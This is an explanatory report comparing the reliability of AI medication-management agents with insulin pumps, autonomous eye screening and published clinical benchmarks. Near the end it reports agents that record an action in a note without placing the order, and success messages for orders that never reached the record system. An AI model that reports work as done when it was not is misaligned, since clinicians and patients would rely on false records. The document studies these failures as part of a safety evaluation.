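Nurses learn to ignore a scanner that raises too many alarms. Baysari and colleagues cite data from six hospitals in which 42% of attempted doses triggered an alert and nurses overrode 78% of the alerts. Only about 10% of the overridden alerts pointed to a real difference between the medicine and the order.

That makes 420 alerts for every 1,000 attempted doses, of which nurses overrode about 328. They were right to override roughly 295 of those and wrong to override the other 33. A nurse who overrode every alert without reading it would seldom see anything bad happen. Another study in the same review found that only 1% of alerts warned of errors with potentially severe consequences. If that also held in the six hospitals, about four of the 420 alerts warned of such errors.

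On the wards Man and colleagues studied, nurses changed what they were doing after 37% of alerts. That is a better response, but the changes could range from preventing an overdose to rescanning the same packet.

In PSNet's *In Conversation with…Eric G. Poon, MD, MPH* (2008), Eric Poon, who led both Boston studies, also warned that staff who bypass a scanner may still feel protected by it and take less care than they did before they had it. His example was early scanners wired to huge medicine carts, which nurses in a hurry might not use. To avoid this, a hospital has to fit the tool to the way nurses work and keep checking how they use it.

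AI agents that ask doctors for help face the same trade-off. Needless escalations take up doctors' time and also get them into the habit of approving requests without checking them. An agent that escalates 200 prescription renewals and catches ten dangerous ones may protect patients less than one that escalates 30 and catches nine, if the doctor reads the 30 properly.

### What is available at home

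At home, the woman lacks most of what makes a scanner work. She has no wristband, but as the only patient there she hardly needs one. The bigger problem is that a tablet loses its barcode when she moves it from its packet to her pillbox. She could scan each medicine's packet while filling the pillbox on Sunday, but the scan wouldn't confirm which compartment the tablet went into.

The common home tools each deal with a different mistake. A pill organiser shows a patient whether she has already taken Tuesday's tablets, which helps prevent double doses. A reminder app tells her when a dose is due, but usually relies on her to say that she took it. A locked automatic dispenser releases one compartment at a set time and may alert her daughter if nobody empties it. Only the dispenser can physically stop her from taking Wednesday's tablets on Tuesday. None of the three corrects a filling mistake.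 If her daughter puts the weekly methotrexate dose in all seven morning compartments, the dispenser will release it every day, causing a dangerous overdose.

There is little evidence that these tools prevent errors. *Impact of packaging aids on medication errors*, a review of organisers, automatic dispensers and similar aids outside hospital, found only four studies that measured errors, none of them randomised. Three took place in residential care and the fourth at a youth camp, so little can be learned from them about an older woman managing alone. The audit described earlier found errors in 4.3% of nurse-filled organisers, which suggests that filling is a weak point even for trained staff.

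It is also unclear how much the devices help people take more of their doses. Scialli and colleagues describe a trial of memory devices that found no benefit. A locked dispenser that alerts a relative might still help, because it does more than a simple reminder. A trial would need to track blood pressure, strokes or hospital admissions, as well as the dispenser's log, to show that the devices improve health.

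Without good figures for these tools, a developer can choose a flattering comparison. Suppose the woman misses 5% of her doses unaided, 2.5% with a locked dispenser and 2% with an AI agent. The agent prevents 60% of the doses she would miss unaided, but only 20% of those she would miss with the dispenser. If the agent also makes a new kind of mistake, such as changing the schedule after misreading a hospital letter, the dispenser could easily be safer. A trial of a home agent therefore needs one comparison group using a dispenser that someone has filled and checked, and another managing as usual.

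## What standards do self-acting medical devices have to meet?

A locked dispenser releases whatever someone has put into it, but some medical devices make medical decisions themselves. Automated insulin pumps adjust the dose of a high-risk medicine on their own, day and night, and an AI system sold in the United States diagnoses eye disease without a doctor. Both had to meet numeric targets before approval, so something close to a reliability threshold already exists for devices that act on their own.

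### How an insulin pump sets its own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood. Injecting too much insulin can lower their blood sugar until they pass out, while injecting too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic. The right dose changes from hour to hour with food, exercise and illness.

*Type 1 Diabetes* (2025), from the German Center for Diabetes Research, describes the three parts of an automated insulin system: a sensor under the skin that measures glucose, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump that delivers it through a thin tube. The Omnipod 5, for example, repeats the calculation every five minutes and aims for a glucose level that the user sets between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to FDA documents republished by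 the consultancy Innolitics. Users still work out and give their own dose before each meal, so the system handles only part of the routine, an arrangement engineers call a hybrid closed loop.

### The limits for the sensor

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out how accurate a glucose sensor must be before it may guide automated dosing, since a wrong reading will lead to a wrong dose. The developer must run a clinical study comparing the sensor's readings with laboratory tests of blood taken at the same time. The accuracy limits differ inside and outside the usual target range for glucose, which is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

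| Sensor reading | Close to the true value | Not badly wrong | Not allowed even once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL | True value above 180 |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | No rule |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% | True value below 70 |

Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also fall within 20% of the true value.

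The percentages apply to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a developer can't pass by scoring 86% on a handful of readings. About 92 of 100 low readings, or about 870 of 1,000, would have to be close enough to clear the 85% limit with 95% confidence, assuming the readings are independent. Small studies therefore need better results, which gives developers a reason to run larger ones.

The FDA allows nearly 30% of a sensor's readings in the middle glucose range to be off by more than 15%, but fewer than 1% to be off by more than 40%. The worst mistake is a high reading when the person's sugar is already low, because the pump would then add insulin and might cause a coma. A sensor fails the standard if it gives even one such reading in the study. The FDA also allows no more than 1% of readings to show glucose rising when it is falling fast, or the reverse.

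A threshold for an AI agent could work the same way. It might allow a fair number of late atorvastatin tablets, very few wrong doses of apixaban, and no cases in which the agent changes methotrexate from weekly to daily. However, meeting that last requirement would only show that no such cases occurred in the test. The FDA's rule doesn't set the number of readings the study needs, and finding no dangerous readings among 300 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

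Even the stricter percentages would be alarming if applied to prescription renewals. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and 1% of those is almost three. Insulin users can tolerate a few bad readings because a better one usually follows within minutes and the pump adjusts, but an agent that wrongly renews a prescription may not review it again for three months.

### No number for the dose itself

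The algorithm has no comparable accuracy limit. In its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), FDA asks for clinical data showing performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This is probably because a laboratory can measure true blood glucose but can't determine a single correct dose of insulin. Two good doctors might choose different doses for the same patient, and both doses might be safe. The same difficulty applies to an agent that changes blood pressure medicines.

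The FDA relies on a long list of safeguards rather than a single number. The controller may take readings only from sensors that meet the accuracy limits and may command only approved pumps. It must keep a record of its commands, alarms and faults so that investigators can find out what went wrong. The developer must show that treatment stays safe when the parts lose contact and that ordinary users can operate the system. The developer must also list every hazard and show that a tested safeguard controls it. Where necessary, the FDA can require the developer to look for rare injuries by continuing to collect data after the product goes on sale.

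That last power matters because studies before approval are small. For the Omnipod 5, Innolitics lists 240 participants, who had three episodes of severe low blood sugar and one of ketoacidosis. With so few episodes, the true rate of severe lows could easily be nearly three times as high. When the FDA authorised the first controller of this kind in 2019, it warned that wrong dose calculations "can still occur", MobiHealthNews reported.

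### Are people safer with the machine?

Automated insulin systems keep blood sugar in the target range for longer. Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, combined 11 randomised trials with 901 participants. Those using automation spent an extra 11.5% of their time in range, or almost three hours a day. The gain was 19.7 percentage points at night and 8.5 during the day, which makes sense because people can't manage their own insulin while asleep.

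The evidence on severe harm is much less clear. Four of the trials reported severe low blood sugar, but with too few cases to tell whether automation made it more or less common. Seven of the eight cases of ketoacidosis were in the automated groups, which were also larger. The paper's abstract still describes the benefits as coming "without increasing adverse events". For type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* pooled ten trials with 786 patients and found an odds ratio for severe lows of 2.13, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 20.83, which includes both a large reduction and a large increase.

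Patient registries can follow far more people. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues compared 7,088 people aged 2 to 20 on automated insulin systems with 6,834 who had a pump and a sensor but adjusted the insulin themselves (*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*).

| Outcome | Automated | Self-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 64% | 52% |
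| Severe low blood sugar, per 100 patient-years | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Coma from low blood sugar, per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The difference in severe low blood sugar could be due to chance, even with roughly 11,000 patient-years in each group. Comas were rarer with automation, but ketoacidosis was 81% more common, which is about one extra case a year for every 128 users. Among users with poor long-term blood sugar control, the ketoacidosis rate was more than three times as high with automation.

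The study was not randomised, and the statistical adjustment may have missed differences between the groups. If the effect is real, users may, like the doctors who stop reading an agent's renewals carefully, be watching less closely because the device usually works well. Karges and colleagues recommended more education for users.

Severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis together occur at a rate of 7.33 events per 100 patient-years with automation and 7.59 without. A regulator who looked only at this combined rate would see little difference and miss the changes in the two separate rates. A threshold for an AI agent should therefore limit each serious kind of error separately.

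### When a part fails

If the Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it stops adapting the dose and gives no more than the background insulin that the user or doctor has programmed. This is a sensible fallback, since the person is then no worse off than with an ordinary pump, but it works only if the system detects that something is wrong.

A sensor that gives false readings is more dangerous than one that stops working. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* describes batches of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that showed glucose as lower than it was, which could lead people to skip insulin or eat too much sugar. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. The figures cover all users, most of whom may have been dosing by hand. A bad production batch can be far less accurate than the sensors tested in a clinical study.

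Safety features cause injuries too. Pumps sound an alarm when they detect a blockage in the tube, but some of Tandem's Mobi pumps raised this alarm when there was no blockage, then stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. Newsroom America (2026), citing a November FDA notice, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28. In AI agent terms, this was a needless escalation, and people were harmed before the pump resumed.

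Software updates can also introduce faults. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a new version that misjudged glucose trends after gaps in the sensor data and could therefore give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to switch the automation off. That recall record covers only 85 pumps, but RegDataLab lists 122,958 in a recall of later versions, which had a defect that could trigger an unexpected correction dose. Both defects were common-cause failures, meaning that every pump with the faulty version could make the same mistake. If a company releases an update to a few dozen users first, it may find such a fault before it can reach 100,000.

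Even the fallback can start at the wrong time. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes a fault that could delay sensor readings and then make the pump dose without them, so it no longer corrected high or low glucose. An error in Dexcom's phone apps also caused users to miss the alert for a failed sensor, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Dexcom issues new recall for CGM apps due to safety risk*. For such cases, the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* advises pump users to keep a backup method of insulin delivery.

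An agent that manages the 74-year-old woman's medicines would need a fallback for each drug. If it loses access to her records, it can probably continue her lisinopril safely for a week. Stopping her apixaban could cause a stroke. Delaying her methotrexate for a few days would be safer than risking an extra dose.

### An AI that diagnoses without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to detect this damage without a doctor reading the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells her to return for screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

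*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the main test, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the correct answers. Before the trial, the researchers set goals for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

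| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system also produced a result for 96.1% of patients. It beat both goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The standard for glucose sensors also uses the figure 85%, but it is considerably harder to meet because the lower confidence bound has to exceed that limit. Under a similar rule, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity.

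Regulators may also accept a device that narrowly misses a performance goal. Innolitics summarises the clearance of a later eye-screening system whose specificity fell slightly short of its goal when it used two images per eye. The company argued that the system would send some healthy people to a specialist but would not miss the sick ones.

Setting a separate goal for each kind of error also suits prescription renewals well, because approving an unsafe request is like missing a disease, and escalating a safe one is like raising a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, neither cut-off would have met both of IDx-DR's goals. The cautious cut-off cleared only 80% of the safe requests, and the looser one caught only 60% of the unsafe ones.

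The accuracy figures are harder to apply to an agent. One with IDx-DR's sensitivity would still approve about six of the 50 unsafe requests. Missing one in eight is more acceptable in eye screening because the damage usually develops slowly and the patient is due back in a year. Many people with diabetes also never see an eye specialist (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026), so they would otherwise go untested. The same review says that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results, and calls this exceptional. A company that had to pay for its agent's wrongful approvals would have a strong reason to choose a cautious cut-off.

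### Why the general safety standard has no number

Most medical device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The company lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk and compares it with limits the company set in advance. It then reduces the risks that are too high, checks that its safeguards haven't created new ones, and weighs what remains against the device's benefits. After the device goes on sale, the company has to keep collecting information and revise its estimates.

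The standard also ranks safeguards, with safer design first, protective features second and warnings last. If an agent might enter the woman's methotrexate as a daily drug, the best safeguard is software that cannot send a daily order for it. A block at the pharmacy is second best, and a warning on the label is the weakest. Tandem's false blockage alarms show why a company also has to check whether its safeguards create new risks.

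ISO 14971 sets no maximum risk because it covers everything from thermometers to heart valves. A one in 100 chance of death would be unacceptable for a thermometer but might be worth taking for a valve that saves most of the patients who receive it. The acceptable risk depends on how ill the patient is, how much the device helps and what the alternatives are.

The drawback is that manufacturers set their own limits. Two companies could both follow the standard while one accepts ten times as many serious errors as the other, unless a regulator objects. The probability of a software fault is also hard to estimate, especially for a language model that might fail only when a patient phrases something unusually. Under the standard, a company that can't estimate a probability must list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. That is a good argument for keeping methotrexate off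 the list of drugs an AI agent may renew, however well the agent does in tests.

### How far the comparison holds

An insulin controller works mainly from glucose readings. A laboratory can check their accuracy, and the next few readings usually reveal a bad dose. An agent that renews prescriptions gets little of this feedback. No laboratory test can establish the correct decision, and harm from a wrong one may appear months later or in another hospital's records.

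Some of the agent's inputs have right answers, though. A developer could measure how often it misreads a drug name, a dose or a kidney result, and set limits as strict as those for sensors. An agent that met those limits could still make bad decisions, just as an accurate glucose sensor doesn't guarantee a good dose. Lisinopril comes closest to the insulin case because the woman can measure her blood pressure at home, but the agent only gets a current reading if she uses the cuff and types in the result that day.

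The devices also have narrow tasks. IDx-DR gives one of two results, and an insulin controller can only change the flow of one drug. A developer can restrict an agent similarly, by allowing it only to renew a listed drug at the current dose or pass the case to a person. But patients can still tell it anything. One might write that she has "been a bit woozy since the new tablets", which could mean low blood pressure, a bleed or a bad night's sleep. A trial with 900 patients can cover the range of eyes a screening camera is likely to photograph much better than the range of messages patients might type.

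The third difference, fixed software, is smaller than it first appears, because device software also changes. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm again in December 2025, and the makers of IDx-DR tested their updated software on images from the original trial, obtaining a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. According to FDA records, software changes caused the iLet fault and the first Tandem defect, so even narrow devices can become less safe after an update.

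Language-model agents make this problem worse. The company that sells the agent may rent the model from another company, which can replace it with a new version every few months. The new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. A developer could keep a set of past renewals that doctors have reviewed and test every new version on it before release, as the makers of IDx-DR did with their images. The developer would need to keep adding cases, because a team that tests each version on the same ones will gradually tune the agent to pass them.

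## How reliable are AI agents at medicine tasks today?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models usually noticed that something was wrong with a patient's medicines, but they often missed part of the problem or proposed the wrong remedy. Most of these tests grade a model's answers to questions. An agent that takes over a routine also has to notice that a task is due, find the right information, send the order, check that it went through and repeat the process next month. A model can answer medical questions very well and still fail at these steps.

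### Reviewing real NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, on the records of 277 adults in north-west England. The model had to find any problems with each patient's medicines and propose a specific remedy. An experienced clinician marked its answers.

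The clinician found problems in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It identified all the problems correctly in 121 of these patients, but also proposed a fully correct remedy in only 71, about a third. Another 71 patients needed no change, and the model correctly left 59 of them alone. It was therefore completely right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. These results suggest that the model could help decide which patients a doctor should see, but that it isn't reliable enough to change their medicines itself.

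Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors, such as misstating what a brand of angina tablet contains. In the other 153, the model missed the context. One woman took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model flagged the two tablets as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one. For a frail 80-year-old woman, it recommended restarting every heart medicine she had stopped nine months earlier.

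About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice, but one could have caused severe harm. The model also did worse for patients on more medicines, averaging 0.83 out of 1 for those taking up to four and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. This is a serious weakness because patients on many medicines have the most to gain from a review.

The clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably made the model look more accurate than it was. But the model had only coded records, without doctors' notes, and couldn't request more information. The prompt also instructed it to be decisive. A newer model with the full record might do considerably better.

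### Harmful advice and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Panels of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by the harm that taking or omitting each one could cause. The results, updated in mid-2026, compare 20 language models and four medical AI tools that search reference sources before answering.

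If a doctor had treated an AI system's advice as complete, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four medical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which is higher than the rate for even the worst system.

One patient had reacted severely to nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose with precautions. However, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed, rather than bad recommendations like Gemini's.

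The grading may exaggerate the omissions, because the scoring software often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add, but an agent acting alone has no doctor to fill the gaps. *IatroBench* (April 2026) also found more harm from omission than from bad advice in all six models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and a version of Claude Opus, though Claude Opus did the scoring.

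Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better with access to AI but still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. They were generalists answering questions that had been hard enough to send to a specialist, so the result doesn't show that a model would beat them at renewing lisinopril, where the patient's history and latest blood pressure matter more than specialist knowledge.

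### Pharmacists with and without a model

In a 2026 study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists checked prescriptions with and without a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. They caught 55% of the faulty prescriptions alone and 98% with the model, while raising about as many false alarms. With the model, they took 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33.

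The gains are impressive, but the test was unlike ordinary work. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the accuracy figures imply that about a third of the prescriptions contained errors, which would have helped keep the pharmacists alert.

An earlier study had less encouraging results. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, from 2025, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in 16 medical specialties. Pharmacists identified 61% of drug-related problems with the model and 46% without it, but the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together could be due to chance. Pharmacists were worse at identifying unsuitable doses with the model than without it. An agent in charge of insulin or methotrexate would need to be especially good at catching dosing errors.

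The accuracy of models working alone can also vary by language. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, GPT-5 judged whether each of 60 descriptions of children's treatment contained a medication error. Half of them did, so guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-5 was right in 81.7% of cases in English and 75.0% in Arabic. Good results in English are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe for a family that speaks another language.

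The largest of these tests, a trial by Korom and colleagues that Normand and colleagues describe, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose record system included a safety check based on GPT-4o made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients' reports of how they fared differed only slightly between the groups, and the difference could be due to chance. The clinicians made every decision themselves, so the trial supports using AI to check their work, which is much easier than taking over a patient's medicines and health routines.

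### When an AI sets the insulin dose

The best trial of AI dosing is reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses recommended by an AI or set by senior specialists. The AI was a dosing algorithm, not a language model. Over five days, patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of their time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI was no more than six percentage points worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

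No patient had severe low blood sugar, but the AI group had only 75 patients, so the true risk could be as high as about 4% per five-day stay. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, who are among the hardest to dose safely.

Doctors reviewed each recommendation on their morning round and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%), though they again saw the AI's answer before judging it, which could have swayed them. If the AI had acted without their review, patients would also have received the eight doses that the doctors rejected. One dangerous dose among those eight would matter more than small differences in the other 752.

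Outside hospital, patients don't always follow the software's recommendations. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which adults with type 1 diabetes used an adaptive AI dose calculator for 12 weeks and an ordinary one for 12 weeks. The AI did not improve their blood sugar, possibly in part because patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime dose recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's.

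*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a trial in which a voice application autonomously managed long-acting insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. This came closer to an agent taking over a patient's medicines, but the task was narrow, more like an insulin pump's than like managing five medicines from three doctors.

General chatbots may choose quite different doses from clinicians. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, gave ChatGPT the details of 60 women who had needed insulin for diabetes in pregnancy. Its starting doses averaged 13.3 units a day more than the women's clinicians had prescribed. None of the women received ChatGPT's doses, so we can't tell which were better. If the clinicians were right, ChatGPT's doses would have put many of the women at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The Shanghai results came from a specialised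 algorithm, so they aren't evidence that a chatbot can safely do the same work.

### Acting in the medical record

Models have become good at short tasks in a medical record, such as looking up a test result or placing one order. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in 91% of such tasks on the MedAgentBench test, and in 98% after its developers added a memory.

Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 real consultations into tasks that took an average of 27 steps. An agent had to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note. Software then checked whether the orders were in the record. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt.

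An agent failed the whole task if it left out one required item, such as a monitoring plan, and Liu and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. The 54% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 54% of the agent's decisions were dangerous. Renewing the 74-year-old woman's lisinopril would be more like the short tasks, while deciding whether her methotrexate is still safe, given her last three kidney tests and a letter from her rheumatologist, would be more like the long ones.

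Hospital discharge, when medicine lists often contain errors, seems especially difficult for AI models. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), models averaged 67.1% on medication safety but 57.3% on discharge planning, their lowest score among four kinds of task.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests whether models diagnose safely and escalate when they should. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, GPT-6 Astra 68.8 and the older GPT-5.2 60.9. An AI wrote the reference answers, and the test doesn't cover managing medicines. Still, the newest models would probably beat GPT-5.5's 46% on the long tasks, though we can't estimate by how much from these scores.

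### Getting the same result twice

An agent's success rate per task is a poor measure of how long it can go without an error. If an agent succeeds at 99% of tasks and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 tasks without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Real errors are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times.

| Model | Tasks completed in a single attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
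|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 19% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks three times in a row. If it had had the same 46% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 10%, so it handled some tasks dependably and repeatedly failed others. A developer could use repeated tests to find the dependable tasks and put the agent in charge of only those. But if the agent misjudges a patient's case once, that patient may get the same wrong decision at every renewal.

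In the NHS study, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged a patient again 96.4% of the time if it had done so at first, but when it had first found nothing wrong, it found nothing again only 62.9% of the time. An agent like this that reviewed a healthy patient every month would eventually raise a false alarm.

Even when an agent places an order every time, the orders may differ. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, running each task five times with identical information. The larger model, at a setting that allows some randomness, placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the content of the orders differed, such as the dose or the test requested. The smaller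 model's orders, at a setting that allows almost no randomness, varied in only three of 20 tasks.

Both models are far weaker than those a company would probably use for prescriptions, so these rates don't carry over to those models. The more important finding is that in 22 of the 43 tasks, MedAgentBench gave all five runs the same failing grade even though the model had done different things. A developer who looked only at the grades would have missed those differences.

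Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested 15 models on general research and airline customer service, not on medical tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the software tools fail. They measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

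Over two years of new models, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did noticeably worse when someone phrased the same request differently. Wu and colleagues similarly found that every model's performance in medicine fell when doctors changed details that should not have affected the advice. A patient might write "I'm out of my water pills" or "please renew furosemide", and a safe agent has to treat both alike.

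### Recognising its own errors

An agent can escalate the right cases only if it can tell which of its decisions are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was, then checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Recent models are much better calibrated than earlier ones, and Claude models did particularly well.

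A well-calibrated agent's confidence can still be useless for deciding which renewals a doctor should see. If the agent gets 95% of renewals right and reports 95% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate the wrong renewals from the right ones. The agent also has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Recent models have generally become better at this in customer service, but not noticeably in the open-ended research tasks, where some of the newest got worse. Prescription renewal with a fixed list of questions is more like customer service, which is a reason to keep the agent's task narrow.

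In a 2026 test by Scale Labs, agents had to reach a verdict from patients' records and written policies. The best of 16 systems reached the right verdict 76.1% of the time. When the test also required a sound investigation, the systems' accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. All 16 also gave a verdict too often when they should have declined to. An agent that reaches the right verdict through a faulty investigation may fail on the next patient, so a developer should check an agent's investigations as well as its verdicts.

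### How agents typically fail

Outdated information is a common source of error. In the NHS study, a 32-year-old woman was taking the contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy from five months earlier. The model did not check whether she was still pregnant before advising her doctor to stop the pill immediately. A home agent will often face this problem because doses change. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) tests this with a simulated patient whose medicine changes on day 12, and the agent needs the current dose on day 45.

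Agents also overlook drugs, even ones in the patient's record. On PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces stomach acid, although one of these drugs, pantoprazole, was on the chart. Unrecorded drugs are even harder to catch. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* warns of this risk when parents ask a chatbot how to treat a child's high blood sugar. If the child had insulin an hour earlier and the chatbot recommends more without asking about earlier doses, the combined insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

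Mistakes with units can multiply a dose. Suppose the 74-year-old woman takes 15 mg of methotrexate each Monday as six 2.5 mg tablets. If an agent writes "15 tablets" instead of "15 mg", she will take two and a half times her dose. This is one of the easiest errors to prevent, because ordinary software can reject any methotrexate order above a fixed limit, whatever the language model writes.

The model often should have asked a question first. One patient in the NHS study took methotrexate together with naproxen, a painkiller similar to ibuprofen. The model spotted the interaction but recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have caused a serious relapse. It should have suggested consulting the specialist who had prescribed it. The model acted too soon in this way for 42 of the 277 patients, and the instruction to be decisive may have contributed.

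Finally, an agent may decide on the right action and never carry it out. On PhysicianBench, the most common failure at the ordering stage was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but didn't place the order. A doctor who read the note would assume the medicine was on its way. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a related fault in MedAgentBench, where an agent gets a success message even though its order is never sent to the record system. When they sent the orders themselves, the system rejected some. A product with the same fault would record renewals as sent when the pharmacy had never received them.

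### What nobody has tested

None of these studies followed a language-model agent that managed someone's medicines at home for months without a person approving its actions. The NHS study and NOHARM graded written advice. The Shanghai trial lasted five days, and a doctor confirmed each dose. Automated insulin pumps have years of evidence from home use, but their task is much narrower.

We therefore don't know how often such an agent would lose track of a dose after a hospital stay, or how it would behave if its developer replaced the model halfway through the year. We also don't know whether relatives would stop checking, or whether patients would have fewer strokes and bleeds. We can't learn these things from a test with a few hundred written cases.

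Trials now under way will fill only part of the gap. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered studies of AI in healthcare and classed 184 as testing semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems. These are concentrated in a few areas where the body's response is easy to measure. One trial compares experienced anaesthetists with an AI that controls a sedative during surgery without a doctor deciding each dose. The patient is under observation throughout, and the AI's task ends with the operation.

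Companies have released health agents without waiting for home trials. According to *MedMemoryBench* (2026), Ant Group's health agent in China, Ant Afu, already has tens of millions of active users and gives them guidance on medicines and chronic diseases. The agent only gives advice, but a patient who follows it every day without asking anyone else has little more protection than if the agent were acting alone.

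## How should an agent's errors be counted and compared with people's?

Suppose a developer ran the missing home trial and its agent made errors with 3% of doses. To judge that figure, the developer would need to know the error rate of the people who do the job now. Published rates are a poor basis for comparison, because researchers differ in what they count as an error, what they divide the errors by and how thoroughly they look for them.

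### Definitions and denominators

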